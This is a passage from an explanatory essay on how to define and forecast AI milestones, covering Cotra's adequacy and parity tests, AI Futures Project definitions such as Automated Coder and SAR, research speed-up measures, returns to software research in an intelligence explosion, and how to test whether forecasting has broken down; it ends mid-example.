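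The losses can also add up to much less than 100%. Suppose the company has enough chips for 100 experiments a year and uses them all. If people alone could run 80 and AI alone could run 90, removing the people reduces output by 10% and removing the AI reduces it by 20%. You can't calculate one loss from the other. If a company says AI has doubled its output, you can infer that it would lose half its output without AI, but not how much it would lose without people.

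Both losses in the table start from the same total, so parity arrives when AI alone produces as much as people alone. People may still be much better at many parts of the work at that point. In the table, two-thirds of the output would still disappear without them.

Adequacy could easily pass without anyone noticing. At that point in the table, the company makes 20 improvements a year with its staff and would make one without them. No company would stop its staff from working for a year to find out whether it would make one improvement or none. In April 2026 Cotra thought AI agents left to do AI research on their own would probably get stuck within weeks. She was not certain, because tens of thousands of them writing terrible code might make a little progress over years.

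The test therefore needs a time limit. A power station might run without staff for days and then stop when something breaks, so it would look adequate over a week but not over a year. In AI research, a short trial might instead miss progress that takes years to appear.

Cotra applies the three milestones to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production is everything physical that AI depends on, including chip factories, the companies that make equipment for them, and power plants. Suppose these industries produce 1,000 chips an hour, robots run by AI could produce 20 an hour alone, and people without AI could produce 700. Removing the people would cut output by 98%, and removing the AI would cut it by 30%. Production would be past adequacy but far from parity, which would require the robots to produce 700 an hour alone.

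A sector like this is independent only if it can make everything it needs to keep running. If it could not make one type of lens used in chip production, the robots would produce chips until the spare lenses ran out and then stop.

Cotra expects research to come first, with a couple of years or less between milestones. Once AI research reaches supremacy, she writes on Planned Obsolescence, the resulting AI could probably learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots and run mines. The main remaining task would be to build enough robots. By the time AI reached supremacy in production, people would be no help with any physical goal whose success an outsider could check, such as launching something into space.

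In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about production. Cotra thinks AI's ability to keep itself going without people is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. They discuss whether robots are good enough and how much of the necessary knowledge people have never written down. An expert on chip factories could help with this disagreement more than an expert on language models, which is a good reason to treat research and production separately.

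### From "can do the job" to "would rather fire"

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines a series of milestones from automated coding to superintelligence. The group has changed the definitions several times.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts with the superhuman coder, an AI that "can do the job of the best human coder" on AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. Under the full definition, an AI company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher must meet the same standard for all AI research, including deciding what to study.

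AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced superhuman coder with Automated Coder (AC) as the main coding milestone. An AC working alone in a present-day company would get as much coding done as the company's human coders would without AI. Like the superhuman coder, it may use 5% of the company's computing power.

The group later defined AC by what a company would choose. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point when a company developing AGI "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for software engineering. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had changed "would rather lay off" to "would rather fire."

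The definition of Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) changed in a similar way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as roughly the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

The new coding milestone is far easier to reach. In a company with 1,000 researchers who all write code, superhuman coders would have to do the work of 30,000 agents, each 30 times as fast as the best coder. That equals the coding output of 900,000 copies of the best coder. An AC only has to match the company's existing 1,000 researchers.

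The AI also no longer has to be able to do any particular person's job. An AI might be worse than a good engineer at planning a large program, but able to write and test 50 versions in the time an engineer takes to write one. It could not do the best engineer's job in the ordinary sense, but the company might still get more done with it than with all its engineers. If so, the company would rather fire the engineers than give up the AI. This standard applies Cotra's concept of parity to coding.

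SAR is harder to reach than parity in AI research, because the AI has to beat the best researchers in the world. Suppose the company in the table above could replace its staff with those researchers, and they could make 25 improvements a year without AI. To reach SAR, the AI would have to make more than 25 a year alone, whereas ten would be enough for parity.

Most people immediately understand "would rather fire", but it defines the comparison less precisely. By 2028, engineers may be out of practice at coding without AI, and much of the company's code may be too complicated for anyone but an AI to maintain. The company might then prefer to lose its engineers partly because they had become less productive without AI. The December wording avoids this problem because it is about how the AI would do in a present-day company. A company's choice can also depend on salaries, or on whether the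 law requires a person to approve the code. A forecaster who uses the short version should add that only the amount and quality of work count, and say which year's engineers the AI has to beat.

Old and new forecasts for SAR are not directly comparable either. In April 2025, SAR meant an AI that was as good as the best researcher, worked 30 times faster, and ran in 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers. The December definition drops both multiples and requires an AC that can also choose experiments and learn from them as well as a company could if all its researchers were as skilled as its best one. If someone's date for SAR has moved forward since April 2025, the new definition may explain part of the change.

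The next two milestones after SAR concern general ability. The group mostly avoids the term AGI because people use it in so many ways. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though under the December wording it only had to be at least as good. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

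To make TED-AI easier to check, the December model uses a hypothetical test in which the system gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It does not have to do all these jobs at once, because there may not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI computing power. Davidson's definition of automation is stricter on this point because it requires enough chips to replace everyone.

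This detailed version of the milestone differs slightly from the short one. To automate a job, an AI needs to do it about as well as the people who have it now, most of whom are not top experts. An AI could pass the 95% test and still be worse than the best lawyers and scientists, so a forecaster has to decide which version to use.

ASI must automate the same jobs and perform twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. Because some professions attract more talented people than others, "median professional" here means the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for that profession.

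The group explains how to measure such a gap for a superintelligent AI researcher, a further milestone for research ability. It imagines a very large population of researchers like those at the company and measures skill, *s*, in standard deviations from the median. The milestone is then

$$s_{\text{AI}} - s_{\text{top}} = 2\,(s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

If skill follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 researchers will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the median, so the AI has to be about 9.7 above it. In a company with 100 researchers, the best is typically about 2.5 above, and the AI only has to reach 7.5. So a company could make the milestone harder to reach by hiring more people. More importantly, probably nobody who has ever lived has come close to 9.7 standard deviations above the median, so there is no person to compare the AI with. Definitions like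 this are fine for a computer model but would be very hard to use to settle a bet.

### Whether general AI is a milestone at all

Some critics think forecasters should stop looking for a date for general AI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that reaching AGI would not mark a sudden change in AI systems or their effects. In their view, if a company announced that it had built AGI, by whatever definition, businesses and policymakers would have no reason to do anything differently. The economic effects would depend on many other inventions that let industries use the AI, and on people changing how they work, which happens only as fast as societies adapt. They expect these changes to take decades, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

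They also ask why, if AGI is such a momentous milestone, it would not be obvious when someone had built it. It hasn't been obvious so far. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Around the start of 2026, Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI or at least met that definition. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that she was one of many who disagreed.

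Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the date when AI gains an ability is a poor guide to when the economy will change. But some effects don't depend on other industries adopting AI. An AI that can do AI research needs only one customer, the company that built it, which already has the chips, the data and a strong reason to use it. Dangerous abilities can also matter before many people have access to them. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to base safety and security measures on what AI can do, but say that policies on jobs and education can be based on its effects on the economy.

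An important change can also go unnoticed. AI research adequacy would be the first time machines could advance a field of research by themselves, and Cotra expects people will probably miss it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody can act on a milestone they cannot see. This is a good argument for choosing milestones that people can check, and it counts against "AGI" much more than against AC, which is at least about one type of work in one type of company.

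Forecasters disagree more deeply about whether a company can develop very capable AI without first putting it to use. *Lab vs. Life* asks in its subtitle what happens if AGI "can't be developed in an ivory tower." If AI has to learn some skills by doing real jobs in companies, it will have to be widely deployed before it has those skills. RAND's three stages would then overlap, and slow adoption would delay SAR as well as the economic effects. Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff assume that a company can use its own computers to teach its AI nearly everything it needs for research. AI research is unusually suitable for this because so much of it is already done on computers.

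Another objection is that AI's abilities are too uneven for any general milestone to mean much. Sarma and colleagues cite a test that compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of thinking. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but GPT-5 still had serious weaknesses in basic areas such as long-term memory. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have an even chance of completing some software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the results are cheap and easy to check. Yet it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%.

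Uneven capabilities cause the most trouble for definitions that include the word "every." An AI that could do 999 out of 1,000 tasks would not count as high-level machine intelligence, and the date of the milestone would depend entirely on the last task, which might be something like folding laundry. A 90% cut-off avoids this problem, but whether AI research still needs people then depends on which tasks are in the remaining 10%. It would if they included deciding which experiments to run, but not if they were all incidental to research, such as planning office events.

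Removal tests deal with this better because they weight each ability by how much the work depends on it. An AI with a serious weakness fails only if the weakness stops the work, so it can still pass by making up for it in some other way. Narrow milestones such as AC and SAR also help, because they let a forecaster say that AI will be able to write all of a company's code before it can choose the experiments, instead of averaging the two dates into one for AGI.

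Uneven abilities can also make milestones arrive together. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one. People are bad at guessing which skills will be hardest for AI, and coding might be the last research skill that AI acquires.

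## Defining stages by how much AI speeds up AI research

A forecaster can also define a stage of takeoff by how fast research is going. For example, a stage might begin when AI is improving three times as fast as it did in 2024. The forecaster then doesn't have to decide which tasks an AI must be able to do. This definition also gives a better idea of how long people will have to react, because committees and elections don't speed up with the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the last century happens ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

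"AI has made research three times as fast" can refer to three different quantities, and these can differ widely within the same company.

### Three kinds of speed-up

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work unaided to match what they get done with AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Such an uplift is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate and would often repeat each other's work. Uplift also differs from the increase in code output. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, but from this Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* only that coding agents had plausibly made each researcher more than twice as fast.

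The speed of algorithmic progress is how quickly researchers find better methods, compared with some earlier period. It rises less than labour uplift does because research also needs experiments.

The overall pace of progress is how quickly AI capabilities improve, again compared with an earlier period. It usually rises even less, because part of the improvement comes from training on more chips.

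Proposed limits on acceleration apply to different quantities. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, suggests that companies could agree not to exceed, say, five times the recent speed of software progress without special precautions. Anthropic's policy threshold is a doubling of the overall pace of progress. If software supplied half of earlier progress, making software progress five times as fast would triple the overall pace, so the first limit would be one and a half times as high as the second, rather than two and a half times.

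### Converting one speed-up into another

Suppose algorithms supplied a share *s* of earlier progress, growth in training compute supplied the rest, and compute keeps growing as before. If algorithmic progress becomes *a* times as fast, the overall pace becomes

$$m = (1-s) + s\,a$$

The overall pace doubles when *m* = 2, which requires *a* = (1 + *s*)/*s*. So *a* must be 3 if algorithms supplied half of earlier progress and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds.

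The value of *s* depends partly on what counts as an algorithm. It is about 0.42 on a logarithmic scale at the growth rates mentioned earlier (about 4.5-fold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms), so algorithmic progress would have to be 3.4 times as fast. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, may add another threefold a year. Counting them as algorithms raises *s* to 0.59 and lowers the required speedup to 2.7.

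The next step is from algorithms to labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important and combine according to a Cobb–Douglas formula:

$$\text{speed of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiments}}$$

If AI speeds up research labour but not the growth in chips for experiments, the labour uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. A speed-up of 2.5 to 3 therefore needs an uplift of about 6 to 9. Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9, because she is unsure how large Anthropic's recent acceleration was and how much of it came from AI.

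The square comes entirely from the assumed formula, which lets better thinking make up for fewer experiments to a moderate extent. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is one for Cobb–Douglas, and higher values mean easier replacement. The table shows what it could take to double the overall pace at other elasticities, with the two inputs still weighted equally.

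| How easily thinking replaces experiments | Labour uplift if *s* is 2/3 | Labour uplift if *s* is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easily (elasticity of 2.58) | About 4.5 | About 6 |
| Moderately (1, Cobb–Douglas) | About 6 | 9 |
| Poorly (2/3) | About 14 | About 42 |
| Not at all (0) | No uplift is enough | No uplift is enough |

The last step allows for diminishing returns. Before AI helped much, hiring and extra chips made up for ideas getting harder to find. When research speeds up, a company uses up the easy ideas sooner, but hiring doesn't speed up, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to keep the pace steady. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress at Anthropic, the necessary uplift is a factor of perhaps ten. She calls this very uncertain, though it is close to what the company's staff report.

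To see where a figure like ten could come from, imagine a company whose algorithms used to double in efficiency every eight months, with each doubling taking about 40% more research effort than the last. AI now makes the company's algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast.

1. On the first day, the company needs a labour uplift of 2.5 squared, or about 6.
2. After four months, it has made 1.25 doublings instead of half of one. The extra three-quarters of a doubling makes the next ideas about 30% harder than the ones it would otherwise have reached.
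3. Research effort therefore has to be about 3.2 times what it would have been, and labour uplift about 10.5.
4. After a year at this pace, the company needs an uplift of about 30.

If each doubling instead took twice as much effort as the last, the company would need an uplift of 18 after only four months. Cotra's figure of ten is a reasonable central guess, but the uplift needed depends on how quickly ideas get harder and how long the acceleration has lasted.

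A forecast of a "tenfold speed-up" could therefore mean a tenfold labour uplift or a tenfold overall pace, which are very different. Before diminishing returns, a tenfold labour uplift makes the overall pace 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast. A tenfold overall pace would need about a 210- to 360-fold labour uplift, unless the supply of chips also grew faster.

A stage defined by the overall pace also needs a fixed baseline. If a company always compared its progress with the year before, it could report "twice as fast" three years in a row, although progress would by then be eight times as fast as at the start. The definition should specify how long the pace has to last, since one unusually good model can make a few months look like an acceleration. It should also specify whether the cause matters, because a company could raise its pace by buying chips faster, with no help from AI.

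### When acceleration sustains itself

A faster pace could be a one-off gain. If AI made all research ten times as fast and then never got any better at research, each year would bring ten years of ordinary progress. That could be very dangerous, but nothing would keep pushing the pace up. In self-sustaining acceleration, the pace keeps rising even if staff and chips stay fixed. When better software alone can sustain the acceleration, people call it a software intelligence explosion.

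Writers since Good have coined many terms for recursive self-improvement. Cunningham (2026) surveyed them in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* and found that most were never used again after the publication that coined them. Forecasters are therefore safer writing out the test for a stage than relying on its name.

Forethought's test assumes that AI can do all the research. In its simplest version, a company has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how much harder the research gets:

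- If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it 18, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half. Progress fizzles out.
- If the number of papers exactly doubles each time, every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.
- If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one also takes 50% more than the last, the doublings take two months, then one and a half, then just over one. On paper, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

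The returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times software doubles in ability when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles once. Progress slows down if *r* is below one and accelerates if it is above one. More precisely, each doubling takes

$$2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next ones take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series would be over in 81 days if nothing stopped it. Something would, because *r* must fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of what the chips can do. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

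Even the case that fizzles gives a roughly 30-fold improvement in less than a year. A pace milestone could therefore arrive without the regime.

This test has the same threshold as the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use, in which a direct effect and a recursive effect must add up to more than one. If doubling efficiency is as good as doubling the number of AI researchers, *r* is the recursive effect divided by one minus the direct effect. With a direct effect of 0.4 and a recursive effect of 0.9, the sum is 1.3 and *r* is 1.5. But *r* describes a company that has already automated its research, so while people still do part of the work, *r* can be above one without progress sustaining itself.

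Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, across computer algorithms of all kinds, efficiency typically improved by 28% a year while the number of people doing the work grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an *r* of around four. Forethought warns that this figure is especially rough. The other published estimates also vary a lot:

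| What researchers measured | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 | Not given |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 | Not given |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |

Forethought raises these figures to about 1 to 4 to allow for new abilities and improvements made after training. It then lowers them to a best guess of about 0.5 to 2, with 1 near the middle, because researchers had a growing supply of chips during the periods measured and would not have one in a software explosion.

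In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they will compress more than ten years into less than one. These years of progress include past gains from both chips and software.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

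Using a single *r* assumes that enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks.

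Suppose a company has 100 human researchers. If AI can do 90% of the work and only people can do the other 10%, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if the AI costs nothing to run. If AI can do 99% of the work but the company only has enough chips to run the equivalent of 50 researchers, it has at most 150 researchers' worth of labour. An explosion needs continued improvement in both what AI can do and how much AI labour the company can run, so each has its own returns parameter, and both must be above one.

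Tadepalli estimates the growth in capability from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The estimated returns are well above one for capability (3.45) but only slightly above one for efficiency (1.07). Both estimates are very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both returns were above one in 49% of runs, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%.

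Tadepalli chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence, which is weak, so the 49% is not a probability. The more useful result is that an explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Forecasters judging whether this regime is near should therefore look closely at how quickly it is getting cheaper to run an AI of a given ability.

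### How fast is an explosion?

Some people define an intelligence explosion as growth that becomes infinite at a definite date. Cunningham and colleagues do, and they distinguish it from self-sustaining acceleration. In the simple models behind *r*, the two are equivalent, because any acceleration that continues forever reaches infinity at a definite date.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this happens because the models treat improvement as continuous. Real AI improves in steps, since a company has to design and train each new system. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time.

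Exponential growth multiplies capability by the same amount in each equal period. If growth rises from 10% one month to 20% the next and 30% the month after, capability grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. Even much larger gains don't change this if the steps stay the same length. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and each is better than the last by a factor of 2, then 4, then 16, then 256. After a year its AI is over 30,000 times as capable, but capability is still finite then and at every later date.

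To reach infinity, a company would have to complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. This happened in the earlier example of Good's machine, where each doubling took half as long as the one before. In reality, steps could not keep getting shorter, because making anything takes some minimum amount of time.

Ord thinks an explosion would more likely have several phases. Progress is exponential at first, while people do the research. It becomes faster than exponential as AI takes over and the generation time falls. When the generation time stops falling, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. It finally slows as AI nears some ceiling. These phases would make good stages for a forecast because companies can record and report generation time.

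The choice of scale can also determine whether growth counts as faster than exponential. Chess programs improve roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a given player grow exponentially. METR's time horizon could even become infinite without anything dramatic happening, since that would only mean that AI had stopped making mistakes on the type of task tested.

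Ord also warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out, because returns that are above or below one today could cross that threshold next year. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point, but add that even a temporary period of self-sustaining acceleration would be notable. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by forecasting a finite event, such as the overall pace doubling twice within two years while chip growth stays the same.

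### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can speed up its own development through three feedback loops, which differ mainly in how long each cycle takes.

The software loop uses the chips that already exist. AI can rewrite the program that manages a model's work in seconds, but better pretraining takes months to produce results. (Pretraining is the long first phase of training, when a model acquires most of its abilities.)

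In the chip design loop, AI finds ways to get more computing out of each chip. It might improve designs that existing factories can make, or invent new manufacturing equipment, which can take decades. The returns to research have been very high. Forethought puts *r* at about seven for computer hardware in general and five for the chips used in AI, though both may be overestimates. The loop still takes time, because a better design has no effect until the new chips are made and installed.

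The production loop makes more chips rather than better ones. AI helps run mines, build factories and generate electricity, or earns money that pays for them. This loop could produce very large amounts of AI, but construction limits its speed.

The loops can support each other. Software progress that would stall by itself might continue if new chips kept arriving. Forethought therefore thinks an intelligence explosion of some kind is more likely than one from software alone. This interaction also makes the regime harder to identify. The test for a software explosion is what would happen with a fixed number of chips, but companies will almost certainly keep buying them. If progress accelerates, someone will have to estimate how much of the acceleration would have happened without the new chips.

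### Would research run out of experiments?

The most serious objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers would have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily thinking can replace experiments. They collected figures on staff, pay and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and checked whether the companies relied more on computing as it became cheaper relative to staff.

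When Whitfill and Wu measured experiments by a company's raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that thinking can easily replace experiments and an intelligence explosion is plausible. But the largest models also grew much larger over the same period, so testing an idea at close to full size took more computing power. When they instead counted the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run, the elasticity was about zero. In that case, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

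It is hard to choose between these results. The data behind the first are somewhat better, but adjusting for model size changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right thing to count. Both results rest on only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training.

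Forethought offers several replies. With better algorithms, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. AI could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear and study the results more carefully. It could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

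The first reply may not work. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm makes both small and large models more efficient. If a company uses the gain to train a better model, a full-size test of the next idea still takes the same share of its chips. Researchers already learn from small experiments, so doing this would help only if AI kept getting better at it. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI can keep learning more from each experiment as its ideas get harder to test.

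Another problem with the historical estimates of *r* is that they depend heavily on hardware growth. In the LessWrong discussion of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a reader quotes Tamay Besiroglu's observation that software and hardware have improved at strikingly similar rates in several fields. This would be an odd coincidence if software progress depended only on researchers. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most efficiency gains depend on scale also suggests that hardware matters. Tadepalli calculates that without those gains, efficiency improved by only about 9% a year. With research staff more than doubling every year, this would make *r* only about 0.1. That is probably far too low, because other researchers find much faster progress, and scale-dependent gains would still count if a company kept working at today's very large scale.

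In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) conclude that the evidence for increasing returns is suggestive but highly uncertain, and that targeted experiments would be the best way to improve it. For example, a company could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare how much they discover.

### Would training take too long?

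Training a leading model can take months. If every improvement had to wait for a new model, progress could not accelerate for long.

A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. Suppose a training run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The company could then train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time, or about 20 days. It could also rely more on improvements that don't require a new model. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a software explosion rather than prevent it.

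Ord's argument suggests that generation time would eventually limit the acceleration, though perhaps only at a very high speed. If training always took at least a month and each model were twice as capable as the last, AI could still become about 4,000 times as capable in a year. The argument is therefore a much weaker objection to the claim that progress could become dangerously fast than to the claim that growth could reach infinity, against which it is strong.

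### Would AI have good enough judgement?

Salvaggio raises the last major objection, that AI's gains on work a computer can check may not carry over to the rest of research, such as deciding what is worth trying. Ord thinks improvement might stop where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become excellent at only one kind of algorithmic improvement. Progress would then speed up for a while and stall once those improvements ran out.

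Tadepalli's high returns for capability seem to count against this, since they suggest that AI is quickly taking over the remaining human work, but they come from time horizons on tasks that METR can score. If choosing a research direction is difficult for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes, the estimate is weak evidence of when AI will be able to do it. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the opposite possibility, that AI becomes much better than the best people at choosing directions and this alone causes an explosion. In a summary for METR, Cunningham and colleagues say they do not find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

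Judgement matters more if experiments are scarce, because a company with a fixed number of chips gets more out of its research mainly by choosing better experiments. If AI stays poor at choosing them, thousands of AI engineers could wait for the same chips to test mediocre ideas. If it becomes better than any person, the company will learn more from each experiment, and the shortage of chips will matter less than we would expect from the historical data.

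## Defining a period that is unpredictable but not catastrophic

Knowing how fast AI is improving does not tell a forecaster whether anyone can foresee its effects, or whether those effects will be good. People often run these two questions together. The word "singularity," for example, can suggest both that nobody can see past a certain point and that something terrible lies beyond it. But a predictable future can be terrible, and an unpredictable one can be fine. If we loosely take a catastrophe to be an event that kills millions of people, all four combinations are possible:

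| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades. | Astronomers find a large asteroid that will hit the Earth in three years, and nobody can deflect it. |
| Unpredictable | Between 2000 and 2020, new methods made DNA sequencing cheaper much faster than a steady trend would have. | In early June 1914, few people expected most of Europe to be at war within ten weeks. |

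The examples of chips and DNA sequencing come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD that uses them as models of how AI might progress.

A forecaster should therefore give separate probabilities for an unpredictable period with a catastrophe and one without, because a single "chance of a singularity" combines the two. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of an unpredictable period by 2035, and a 15% chance that such a period would include a catastrophe. That makes a 51% chance of an unpredictable period without a catastrophe and a 9% chance of one with it.

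### The event horizon

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "singularity" for the point after which our models of future progress stop working, because minds much smarter than ours will shape events and we can't predict what they will do.

In 2007 Yudkowsky pointed out that people were using the word for three different ideas, which he called schools:

- The event horizon school follows Vinge. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and no light from inside it can reach us. This school thinks smarter-than-human minds will hide the future in a similar way.
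- The intelligence explosion school follows Good and expects AI to improve itself faster and faster.
- The accelerating change school, which people mostly associate with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects technology to keep following smooth exponential curves.

Someone could believe mild versions of all three, but strong versions of the event horizon and accelerating change contradict each other. In 2005 Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 and predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. If he can predict that, there is no event horizon in 2045. AISafety.info notes that AI alignment researchers no longer use "singularity" much, partly because its meaning has been so inconsistent.

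Barnett describes the event horizon as essentially the opposite of a continuous takeoff, in which AI develops roughly as people would expect from past progress. Beyond an event horizon, big advances could come without warning, and safety plans that rely on steady progress would fail.

Predicting a steady trend contradicts predicting an unpredictable period only if both claims are about the same quantity, and they often aren't. The number of transistors on a chip followed a steady trend for decades, but nobody could have predicted social media from it. AI's test scores could also rise smoothly while its effects on politics became impossible to foresee. A forecast of an unpredictable period therefore has to specify what will become unpredictable.

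Vinge's argument also rules out fewer predictions than it seems to. If you could predict every move a chess grandmaster would make, you could play as well as the grandmaster, but you can predict that the grandmaster will beat you without knowing the moves. Similarly, if we know what a very capable AI is trying to do, we might foresee what it will achieve without knowing how. Incentives can also help us predict what companies and governments will do. A company that is losing a race to build better AI will probably try to get more chips, even if we have no idea what its next model will be able to do.

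Physical limits also remain. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that, on current trends, a leading training run in 2030 could need about 6 gigawatts of power. All the data centres in the United States now use about 20. Nobody can build power stations on that scale in a week. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, describes a scenario in which 10,000 robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055. Their number doubles every year for ten years and then every six months for another ten. It is easy to calculate that there would be about ten trillion robots by 2075, but much harder to say what they would be making.

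### A horizon that moves

Critics of the event horizon expect the limit of what people can foresee to keep moving forward as AI develops, as it has in the past. Nobody in 1925 could have described the world of 2025, but people in 2020 could have described most of it, and the future never became completely unpredictable in between. The Second Thoughts essay allows that even an unrecognisable world may feel natural to people who live through the changes day by day.

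This is a good objection to the idea of a single date when prediction stops working, but the distance to the horizon can still shrink. Suppose people can usefully foresee ten years of technological progress at the old pace. If progress becomes ten times as fast, they can see only one year ahead, and if it becomes 100 times as fast, about five weeks.

Similarly, a driver in fog never reaches the edge of what is visible, but is in danger once the car can't stop within the distance they can see. The future becomes dangerously unpredictable for a government that takes two years to pass a law when the government can see less than two years ahead. A company that can change its plans in a month could cope for much longer.

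AI might also improve forecasting. Forecasters would then be able to foresee more than the ten years of progress in this example, which might offset some or all of the acceleration's effect on predictability.

### Testing whether prediction has failed

A forecaster can check for an unpredictable period by using a scoring rule to test whether expert forecasts still beat a naive baseline, such as assuming that events will happen as often as they did last year.

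The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Skill measures how much a forecaster improves on the baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's Brier score}}{\text{baseline's Brier score}}$$

Suppose a forecaster gets ten questions a year about whether particular AI events will happen in the next 12 months. In the past, 30% of such events have happened, so the baseline forecast is 30% for every event. Each year the forecaster gives three events an 80% chance and the other seven a 10% chance.

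In an ordinary year, three events happen, two that the forecaster thought likely and one they thought unlikely. The squared gaps are 0.04 twice, 0.64 once, 0.81 once and 0.01 six times. They add up to 1.59, and averaging over the ten events gives a score of 0.159.

In a strange year, six events happen, and only one of them is among the three that the forecaster thought likely.

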